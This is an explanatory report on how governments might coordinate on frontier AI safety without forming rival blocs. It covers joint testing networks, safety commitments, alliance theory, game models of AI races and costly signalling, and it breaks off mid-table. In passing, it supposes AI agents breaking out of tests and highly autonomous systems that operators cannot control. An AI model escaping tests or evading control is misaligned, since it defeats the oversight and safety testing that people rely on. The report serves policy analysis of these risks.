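# International coordination on frontier AI safety without forming rival blocs

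## What counts as a bloc, an alliance or hedged cooperation

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments and developers coordinate on the safety of these models mainly through joint testing and safety commitments. In joint testing, bodies from several countries evaluate models with agreed methods. A safety commitment is a public promise by a state or developer to test, limit, report on or withhold an AI system under stated conditions. The United States and China lead the field and are rivals, so a group that includes only one of them can look like an alliance against the other. If the government outside the group then pushes its developers to work faster, or stops sharing information about accidents, the group has increased the danger it was formed to reduce.

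A meeting in Vancouver in July 2025 shows how the problem arises. There, the testing network, a group of government institutes now named the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published the results of a joint test of AI agents, which are programs that use software tools to plan and carry out tasks on their own. The European Commission reported in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) that its AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part of the test. The network does not include China, according to the membership list in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which names Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

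An official in Beijing could interpret the meeting as innocent or hostile, and the announcement is consistent with both. On the innocent interpretation, the members were comparing test methods, and China had little to contribute. Its counterpart body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, existed mainly to represent the country in talks abroad, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found no sign that it was structured to test frontier models itself. On the hostile interpretation, the United States and several of its treaty allies had worked together without China to study how well AI agents perform cybersecurity tasks, which is knowledge an attacker could also use.

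### What governments test for, and why they want to do it together

According to AISI's description of the network's guidance, evaluators first define what they want to find out and choose relevant benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks). They set the conditions under which the model answers and the criteria for scoring, so that two laboratories can compare results. They then try to get the best performance the model is capable of, a step called elicitation. If testers fail to draw out a dangerous ability, a patient attacker could still do so. Evaluators need access to the model for this work, and developers mostly grant it by choice. Britain's institute sees models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

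Safety commitments vary considerably in how demanding they are. Six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have backed a "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, though BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that nobody has yet explained how enforcement would work. In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, went further and called for mandatory testing before release and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. Many of the signatories were middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China that have real technical or diplomatic influence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control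 call*, lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the absentees. The governments of the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not back the Paris call either.

Governments want to coordinate partly because the harm crosses borders. A model released in one country is soon used everywhere, and an agent that breaks out of a test in one country can attack computers in another. They also want to coordinate because of competition. A developer that holds a model back for three more months of testing may lose customers and its lead to a developer that does not, and a government that orders the delay may lose the business to other countries. Jervis (1978) observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that where no authority can enforce international law, policies that reward everyone if all cooperate may bring disaster on whoever cooperates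 alone. Caution is less risky when the rival is cautious too, so for this purpose an agreement among friends is a poor substitute for one that includes the rival.

Some common ground exists on what to be cautious about. An opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), names four dangers that recur in official documents across very different political systems:

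- AI-driven cyberattack on critical infrastructure or on nuclear command and control;
- help for terrorists or others who want to make biological or chemical weapons;
- persuasion and manipulation on a large scale;
- highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot predict or control.

The piece draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), the report covers both leading AI powers, the European Union, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, and three large developing countries, Brazil, India and South Africa. There is even rough agreement on which models deserve scrutiny. South Korea's implementing decree and a Chinese standards framework both set a marker near 10²⁶ FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The GCSP piece proposes a reference band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷,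 combined with evidence of unusual capability. The other items on the common list are testing before release and reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours.

"Agreement" overstates the overlap, because nobody negotiated the list. It comes from comparing a Korean law, Chinese technical standards, a discussion draft in the US Congress and the internal framework of G42, an Emirati company. These range in legal force from binding to purely voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of voluntary government access to models before release and rejects licensing. The GCSP piece also acknowledges that the fourth danger is the most debated. The Centre was itself involved with the report and hosted its launch, according to its notice *The essential convergence* (2026). Still, the overlap shows that a Chinese and an American regulator could test for the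 same few things without first settling anything else.

### Alliances, blocs, clubs and states that hedge

An alliance, in the strict sense, is a formal promise between states to help one another in a military conflict. NATO is an example. The Stimson Center's *Assessing American Alliances Interactive Map Guide & FAQ* uses about the same definition, counting a country as a US security ally if it has a written agreement with Washington that contains an explicit American defence commitment. By this standard, a group that only tests AI models is not an alliance, whatever other ties its members have.

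A bloc is a group of states that aligns its policies across several fields against, or apart from, a rival group. It does not need a defence treaty. The Soviet Union and its Eastern European partners formed a bloc during the Cold War, coordinating trade through Comecon and defence through the Warsaw Pact. Because a bloc covers several fields, a government that joins for one purpose finds that the other members expect it to align with them on the rest. A club is a looser group that limits membership and shares benefits or rules among its members, whether or not it opposes anyone. The Schengen countries of Europe, for example, have abolished routine border checks among themselves and apply common visa rules to outsiders, and other governments do not regard this as a move against them.

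Many states prefer not to choose between rival powers. Hedging means keeping working ties with both so as not to depend on either. India, for example, revived its security talks with the United States, Japan and Australia in 2017, and the next year signed a contract for Russian air-defence missiles. In AI, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026, gives hedging governments a second forum to join.

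### The security dilemma, outside and inside a group

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another state feel less safe and respond in kind. Jervis's example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping lanes, but such a fleet could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, so it threatened every other maritime state whether or not Britain intended it to. The British correctly saw the German navy as a weapon aimed at them, but often overlooked that their own navy left German colonies and trade vulnerable.

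Fear of this kind extends to groups. Churchill, as First Lord of the Admiralty, worried about the warships of small countries because "some diplomatic combination" might one day bring them into line against Britain. A great power may fear a network of capable middle powers for the same reason.

Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, applied the security dilemma to relations between allies. An ally must choose how firmly to support its partners. If it supports them too closely, it risks entrapment, which means being dragged into a conflict over a partner's interests that it does not share, or shares only in part. If it holds back, it risks abandonment, which for Snyder means that a partner fails to honour a specific obligation when the time comes. Snyder credits both concepts to Michael Mandelbaum, but he himself showed how this choice interacts with the choice between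 firmness and conciliation towards the adversary. A firm commitment deters the opponent but may make the ally more reckless, while a vague one gives leverage over the ally but encourages the opponent to press harder. Governments therefore try to restrain the ally without alienating it and to deter the opponent without provoking it.

Snyder's main historical example is the decade before 1914. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, understood that the steady tightening of the Entente with France and Russia was feeding German fears of encirclement. He could do little to calm those fears, because he worried that France and Russia would desert Britain if he tried. In the same way, worries about one another may stop the members of a group from reassuring an outsider, even when they want to. In a note, Snyder acknowledged a weakness in the example. Fritz Fischer and other later historians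 have argued that Germany wanted the war, in which case more reassurance might have changed little.

RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have not identified any American case of entrapment, meaning a war in which a US commitment emboldened a partner to behave aggressively and the United States then fought on its behalf. A milder process, in which the United States acted to protect its reputation for keeping promises or came to treat an ally's interests as its own, contributed to its wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. Most of this literature concerns formal treaties, which let a state write down the limits of its promise. Britain, however, sent its fleet into the Black Sea to support the Ottoman Empire in January 1854, two months before the two had an alliance treaty. Arrangements among AI institutes are also informal and have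 no written limits.

Abandonment and entrapment apply only loosely to AI, but the worries are recognisable. In the autumn of 2026, after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Because the arrangement was voluntary, a refusal would not have been abandonment in Snyder's sense, but Britain's dependence was much like that of an ally. A government would face something like entrapment if it joined to compare test results and later came under pressure to adopt its partners' export controls.

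### Signals and hedged cooperation

States try to escape the dilemma by signalling, which means acting or speaking to change what another government believes about them. Reassurance is signalling meant to convince a rival that one will not exploit its restraint. When Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles during the Cuban missile crisis, he also told Kennedy that Soviet leaders knew they could not attack the United States successfully, so Kennedy had no reason to strike first. But an aggressor can say the same thing. A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would find too damaging or risky to imitate. Gorbachev sent such a signal in December 1988 when he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and pull six tank divisions out of Eastern Europe, giving up the units that an invasion would have needed.

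Statements can carry information even when issuing them requires no sacrifice. Trager's *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* analyses public support for a smaller partner, which may embolden the partner to take risks and so make the supporter more likely to have to step in. A government that did not mean its support would hesitate to run that risk, so a rival has reason to take the statement seriously. By the same reasoning, an outsider may learn something from a warm communiqué issued after a joint test.

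A confidence-building measure is a more limited step, such as notification or exchange of information, meant to reduce misreading between rivals. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European states, the United States and Canada agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, so that nobody would mistake an exercise for an invasion. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI incident channel. This channel is also a confidence-building measure.

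Hedged cooperation goes further. It is cooperation with a rival on a narrow matter while each side keeps competing and protects itself against the other's defection. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a whole class of weapons, admitted each other's inspectors and kept their long-range arsenals. Snyder describes the logic in a note: rivals that have already insured themselves against the worst can afford to ask whether some conciliation would pay, provided they guard against exploitation. (The similar word is a trap. Hedging describes a third state between two rivals, hedged cooperation the rivals themselves.)

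Jervis suggests two ways to make cooperation safer. One is to break a large bargain into small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its part before risking more. The other is inspection, which cannot guarantee anyone's future intentions but does give warning. The current term in AI policy is verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could allow the two countries to cooperate on a wider range of risks.

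### Four questions for judging a group

No treaty or scholarly work sets a test for when a safety group works as a bloc, so the four questions below were written for this report. The answers for NATO during the Cold War and for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, show the two extremes.

| Question | NATO in the Cold War | ITU |
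|---|---|---|
| Does entry depend on political alignment or on a stated criterion? | Alignment: members invite new states by unanimous agreement | Stated criterion: any UN member state may accede |
| Is an obvious rival shut out? | Yes: the Western powers turned down a Soviet request to join in 1954 | No: the United States, China and Russia all belong |
| Do members owe one another anything against that rival? | Yes: an attack on one counts as an attack on all | No |
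| Is the common work tied to measures that deny the rival technology? | Not by treaty, but nearly the same governments ran export controls together | No |

For an AI group, the "common work" in the last row is its safety work. NATO is hardest to classify on that row. CoCom, the body that kept advanced Western technology from the Soviet Union, was separate from NATO, held its own meetings and had no treaty behind it. But its membership overlapped so heavily with NATO's that the legal distinction probably did little to reassure the Soviet government. AI safety groups are likely to raise the same difficulty, because the governments that test models are often the ones that restrict chip sales.

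On the second question, a rival's absence counts as exclusion only if the members refused it, not if it declined to join or had no suitable body to send. An arrangement can pass on all four questions and still involve rivalry. In 2022 an American and a Russian candidate ran against each other for ITU secretary-general, but they did so inside the organisation, where both sides had a vote.

### Why appearance matters separately from intention

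A group with sincerely defensive aims can still alarm outsiders, who see its membership and timing but not its motives. Jervis gives the example of a 1949 Senate hearing on the North Atlantic Treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation claiming to be its target should recall that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. By this reasoning, a Soviet objection was proof of Soviet guilt. Neither man allowed for the possibility that a government with no plan to attack might still be afraid.

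In a similar case on 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and infrastructure. It refers to "hostile actors" without naming China. The same day, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded the next day that there should be "no drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings". This account comes from *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government, but these details rest on official statements. The declaration is formally separate from the testing network, but analysts in Beijing can easily see that the memberships overlap. Six of the network's ten members signed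 it: Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

A group need not take every complaint at face value. A government may call a group exclusive because it is frightened or because the charge helps keep other states from joining, and it may use the same words in either case. Jervis also warned against mistaking aggression for insecurity. British leaders in the 1930s, mindful of how the First World War had begun, treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances, and the policy "helped destroy Europe".

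### What kinds of evidence bear on the question

Formal models derive what follows from assumptions about what governments want and what they know about each other. They can show under which assumptions a partial coalition may speed up a race, but not whether those assumptions hold for the US or Chinese government. Experiments can vary a signal and measure how people interpret it, but the participants are rarely heads of government.

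Statistical studies of alliances cover many more cases than historical case studies do, but in less detail. The Norwegian defence research institute FFI criticises large datasets for paying too little attention to the wording and context of each treaty, and for counting an ally as faithful only if it goes to war, which ignores every lesser form of help. Cooperation on AI safety always falls short of going to war, so this measure would miss it. Historical cases show the order of events and sometimes what officials were thinking, but there are few good ones, and it is easy to pick those that suit an argument.

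The record of AI diplomacy is the most direct evidence, but it is also the thinnest, because it goes back only a few years and much of it reaches the public through one side's officials. For instance, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) relies on the US Treasury secretary for its report that the two leaders agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Proposals for new agreements are arguments rather than observations, but they state the conditions their proponents think necessary, which readers can compare with what governments have been willing to do.

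## Game models of racing, trust and partial coalitions

A government deciding whether to slow its AI developers has to consider what it would gain by racing and what it expects its rival to do. Game models separate these two considerations. Each player chooses from a short list of options, and each combination of choices gives each player a payoff, a number for how much it values the outcome. Jervis used two such games to show why two governments may fail to achieve restraint even when both prefer it.

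### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

The stag hunt, or assurance game, comes from Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well. If one runs after a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, so none has reason to desert unless he suspects that another will. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, and in a single round, defecting is the better choice whatever the other does.

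The table gives illustrative payoffs for one of two governments in an AI race. The two games differ in a single number.

| Outcome for this government | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. In the stag hunt, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if p is above 2/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for any probability p. A government with these payoffs races even if it is certain that its rival will not. Signals of good intent cannot help, so the payoffs have to change, for instance through penalties for racing or inspections that make a secret lead harder to gain. Jervis adds that if the same two players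 expect to keep meeting indefinitely, the prisoner's dilemma comes to resemble the stag hunt, since each would give up the power to defect if the other gave it up too.

Researchers disagree about which game describes frontier AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also arrives at a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any state that pauses alone loses security. But the formula leaves out safety, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The conclusion holds for a government that cares only about its relative position, but one that also fears an accident may have the payoffs of a stag hunt.

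Officials can make the same mistake when they list their options. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum recommended building after comparing the cases in which Britain alone, Russia alone or both built a railway, but it omitted the case in which neither did.

In the stag hunt, modest changes to the payoffs can greatly change how much trust restraint requires. Raising the payoff for joint restraint from 4 to 5 lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. Cutting the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2, for a joint race from 2 to 1, or raising the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1 has the same effect. Jervis thought the last of these changes mattered most, because fear of exploitation chiefly drives the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what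 its rival does. American officials disagreed on this point in the hydrogen bomb debate. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

### How an exclusive coalition can tip a rival into racing

Suppose a government outside a safety coalition has the stag hunt payoffs and believes there is a 0.7 chance that the coalition's members will restrain. Its expected payoff is 2.8 from restraint and 2.7 from racing, so it restrains. The members then start testing models together and refuse to let it join. If its estimate drops to 0.6, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it races even though nobody's intentions have changed. The members, seeing it race, may lower their own estimates, and in Jervis's account suspicions that begin this way tend to confirm themselves.

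A coalition can produce the same result without any loss of trust. If its members pool talent and computing power, a rival that restrains itself alone falls further behind than before. If the payoff for restraining alone drops from 0 to −1, the threshold rises to 3/4, so an estimate of 0.7 is no longer high enough to justify restraint.

A coalition can also make restraint easier. Suppose the outsider faces two states that decide separately, thinks each will show restraint with probability 0.8, and loses out if either races. The chance that both show restraint is 0.64, which is too low for restraint to be the outsider's better choice. If the two states commit to a single joint decision, and the outsider thinks they will choose restraint with probability 0.8, restraint becomes its better choice. A coalition's effect therefore depends largely on whether its members have promised to limit their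 own development or only to help one another.

### Reassurance by Bayes' rule

Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, modelled reassurance as a problem of incomplete information, in which a government does not know whether its rival is benign or hostile and learns from what the rival does. Here, a benign rival has the stag hunt payoffs and holds back if it feels safe enough, while a hostile one has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and races regardless.

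Start with a belief of 0.5 that the rival is benign. The rival then sends a signal that 90% of benign governments would send but only 30% of hostile ones, because it is costly to a government that plans to race. Bayes' rule divides the probability of a benign sender by the probability of any sender:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

The signal raises the government's belief from below the 2/3 threshold to above it, so a government that would have raced now restrains itself. If it expected the signal and did not receive it, its belief would fall from 0.5 to 0.125. If 45% of hostile governments could send the signal, receiving it would only just raise the belief to 2/3.

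The same rule can account for the damage the exclusive coalition does. If 45% of benign governments and 70% of hostile ones would form such a group, news of its formation lowers the probability an outsider assigns to the government being benign from 0.7 to 0.6. This probability falls whenever hostile governments are more likely than benign ones to form exclusive groups, even if some benign governments also form them.

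But even a benign rival may race out of fear. If it holds back only 85% of the time, a player who believes with probability 0.75 that the rival is benign can expect restraint with a probability of about 0.64, which is again below the threshold. Reassurance may therefore fail unless both sides receive it.

### Models in which safety costs speed

The stag hunt treats restraint as all or nothing, but AI race models usually let each player choose how much safety to give up for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the earliest of the well-known models, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team gets 1 if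 it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams.

When no team knows any capability, including its own, each team's equilibrium safety level is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. At this level, the gain from a small cut in safety equals the loss. The cut raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But it also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. Each team therefore takes less care when there are more teams or when they are more hostile.

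The following chances of disaster come from the paper's formulas with e = 1 and µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams are the ones that cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

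Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging groups to merge, which seems to favour coalitions, but they also found that enmity always raises the risk. A merger that excludes a rival may increase enmity. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, safety depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Merging five teams into two therefore does not make the race safer if enmity rises from 0.4 to 1, because the product is 2 in both cases.

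Their finding that information is dangerous depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed that assumption for a race between two states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In this model, better performance raises a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. A lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and over 99% when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety raises the chance of winning by more.

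The effect of revealing capabilities depends on how far apart the states are. States that learn they are far apart compete less, since the weaker one has little hope of winning and the stronger one has little need to hurry. States that learn they are close cut safety drastically to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except when the race is highly decisive. Publishing capability scores from joint tests could therefore reduce competition in a lopsided race but intensify it in a close one.

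Both models have only one round, so players cannot respond to each other's moves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust their speed continuously. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions, advances at a fixed rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. The paper compares racing at full speed with pacing, in which the firms keep level with the threshold.

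The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for the risk that racing creates. In one example, the threshold advances at half the firms' top speed, and a firm's own capability raises its profit twice as fast as its rival's capability lowers it. Below a hazard of 0.5, firms that start level will not keep pacing permanently, because each earns more from a joint race than from joint pacing. Above 1, permanent racing breaks down because a leader gains by slowing briefly. Between 0.5 and 1, both patterns are stable, much as in the stag hunt. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm with a slight lead earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races at once. It therefore races, although both firms would earn more if they paced together.

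Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that breaks the pace can build a lead before its rival responds if internal models stay hidden until release. At intermediate hazards, pacing may survive only if the rival finds out soon enough. Information in this model lets a player punish cheating, an effect that Armstrong and colleagues' one-round race leaves out. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

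### Why shared safety knowledge can speed up a race

Sharing safety research with a rival can backfire, even though it looks like the easiest form of cooperation. Safer technology can encourage more risk-taking, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) worked out when this happens between two states.

In each period of the model, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Waiting may bring new knowledge, and a state that reaches the highest of three knowledge levels can no longer cause a disaster. The most powerful version is more likely than the weaker one to win the race, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. Losing to the rival harms a state less than a disaster does.

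In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state starts a step ahead. If each deployment of the most powerful version carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster, both states deploy it whenever they can. Between about 17% and 20%, a calmer pattern becomes possible, in which the laggard waits and neither state uses the most powerful version unless they draw level. Above about 20%, the leader can also wait, and even states that are level use only the weaker version.

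Now suppose a new safety method cuts the risk of the powerful version from 21% to 16%. Each deployment is safer, but both states now deploy it at every stage, so the overall chance that the race ends in disaster rises. That chance falls again only if the method makes the technology much safer still. Stafford and colleagues improved safety for both states at once. If the leader instead gives the method to a laggard that lacks it, the logic suggests that the laggard will be the one to speed up, which puts pressure on the leader to take more risk.

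The most important limit to this argument is enmity. Bitter rivals are often already willing to deploy the riskiest version, so they have little caution left to give up. In the draft's model, safety insights are therefore more likely to reduce total risk when enmity is high. Sharing safety knowledge is most likely to backfire between rivals that are holding back because they fear an accident.

The kind of safety knowledge also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a method that only lowers the hazard at a given level of capability favours racing, as in the draft. Research that makes the safety threshold advance faster discourages racing, because firms that keep pace with the threshold give up less growth. Even then, racing can remain stable if each firm expects the other to race. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because one safety technique may do both, and some also make a model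 more capable.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return for the leader sharing other technical discoveries. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping it. When the rewards of leadership are high, however, it can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large.

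Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue for sharing despite such difficulties. Whoever first deploys an AI far beyond human ability will need to know how to control it, and joint research makes it more likely that they will. Their argument is strongest if the race would go ahead anyway.

The same models suggest that it can be dangerous for a coalition to keep a rival slightly behind. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard facing a moderate adversary does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is close enough to have a chance of catching up, it gambles on using the technology while still behind, and the shared risk falls when it draws level. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly found that human players were more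 likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. The players were not governments, but a coalition that hopes to make a capable rival cautious by outpacing it should take the result seriously.

### More than two players

None of the recent models discussed here contains a coalition of states with a rival outside it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) comes closest. It allows any number of players in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Any two players can make a deal that raises the value of both their projects. If the projects are worth 10 and 6 and cooperation increases their combined value by a fifth, each partner gains 1.6. The deal does not affect the other players, who neither lose ground nor become more suspicious, so the model leaves out the reaction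 that makes exclusive groups risky.

The paper's formulas also show why fear of a shared disaster may not stop a race. If the risk of disaster is the same whether a player deploys first or lets someone else do so, the expected damage cancels out when the player compares the two choices. Suppose the project is worth 20, the technology works safely 80% of the time, a disaster causes everyone a loss of 100, and deployment costs the leader 10. If the follower gets a tenth of the project's value and the leader gets the rest, the leader expects to lose 15.6 and the follower 18.4. Each would rather lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Doubling the loss from a disaster makes both far worse off but leaves the difference between them unchanged. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the cancellation also holds for every pair of players when there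 are more than two.

This result assumes that someone else will deploy at the same level of safety. A player that could persuade the others to wait would face a different choice, so players' expectations about each other are again decisive. Persuading the others is probably harder when there are more of them. *Are We Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a moratorium as a single choice by two states and, in its discussion of extensions, predicts that a moratorium would be rational in fewer situations if more states were involved.

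*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a two-company race to more companies and has language models play it. Unsafe development moves a company forward 1.5 steps a round instead of 1, and a race lasts nine rounds on average. A company that has taken too many risks may lose everything it has earned, but its accident does not harm the other companies. The game can therefore show how players respond to competition, but not to the fear of one another's accidents.

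### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a country as a single player or leave governments out. But in frontier AI, governments make promises while companies build the AI systems. Suppose a rival is 90% confident that a government sincerely wants restraint and 70% confident that, if so, it can control its developers. If restraint requires both, the rival would put its chance at 63%, just under the stag hunt threshold, and further assurances of sincerity could not raise that above 70%. Companies also influence what governments believe. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race with China comes from the US technology industry, which has an interest in policies that favour competition. They doubt that China is yet racing towards superintelligence. If American officials believe that it is and act on that belief, they may start a race themselves.

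Governments are also divided internally. President Trump has insisted that whoever wins AI wins, yet his administration has allowed exports of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A single set of payoffs cannot represent both policies, and a rival has to guess which group of officials will prevail. Jervis pointed out that leaders cannot bind their successors, so even an accurate estimate of a government's intentions may soon be out of date.

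The models also tend to assume that everyone agrees on how dangerous the technology is. Rendall and colleagues warn that even responsible developers are likely to disagree about the danger, and that the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. If five developers independently judge a dangerous system and each has a 10% chance of wrongly calling it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers players whose beliefs about the risk differ, but its main model gives both players the same risk and the same loss from a disaster.

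Disagreement about the likelihood of an accident can even change which game the governments are playing. A government that thinks an accident unlikely may value racing alone at 5, while its rival values it at 3. No signal of the rival's good intentions would then persuade the first government to hold back, but evidence about the technology might persuade it, such as the results of a test it helped to run.

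## Experiments and statistics on how rivals read signals

Game models rely on assumptions about how a rival interprets a signal, such as the percentages invented for the Bayes example. Political scientists have tried to replace such assumptions with evidence, mainly by asking people to judge a foreign state that makes costly threats or promises. Others have counted how often states with allies are attacked. Most of this research is about threats of war, so applying it to AI safety takes some care.

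### Tying hands and sinking costs

The idea that a state can gain credibility by limiting its own choices is usually traced to the economist Thomas Schelling. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) describes the problem Schelling was addressing in the 1950s. The United States had made security commitments around the world and needed its adversaries to believe that it would go to war over them.

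Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to be believed. Leaders who tie their hands face a penalty only if they break their word. The usual example is a public commitment, after which voters at home may punish them for backing down, a penalty political scientists call an audience cost. Leaders who sink costs spend something up front that they cannot get back, as when they pay to mobilise troops.

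A penalty for breaking a promise and a sunk cost work differently when the aim is to reassure. Suppose a hostile government would gain 5 by breaking a promise of restraint. If the penalty is greater than 5, even the hostile government will keep the promise, and a benign government loses nothing because it never meant to break it. A sunk cost doesn't change the later temptation, so it can only help the rival tell the two kinds of government apart. Suppose a benign government values being trusted at 3, while a hostile one values it at 5 because it plans to exploit the trust. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the hostile government will also deter the benign one. Sunk costs can therefore reassure only where benign governments have more to gain from being trusted than hostile ones.

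Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applied Fearon's distinction between tying hands and sinking costs to international bodies, which may bind their members or reveal what the members intend. An AI safety group could tie its members' hands by requiring them to withhold any model that fails a joint test. Members could sink a cost by paying for a shared laboratory.

### Four kinds of costly signal

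Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types of costly signal differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Fearon had named two of the four possible combinations, and Quek called the other two installment costs and reducible costs.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

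| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Does the bill depend on its later conduct? | AI examples from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models; votes in multilateral bodies |
| Sunk | Now | No | Licensing and registration rules; large investments in test facilities |
| Installment | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Sustained verification of AI systems; tools that account for chips in data centres |
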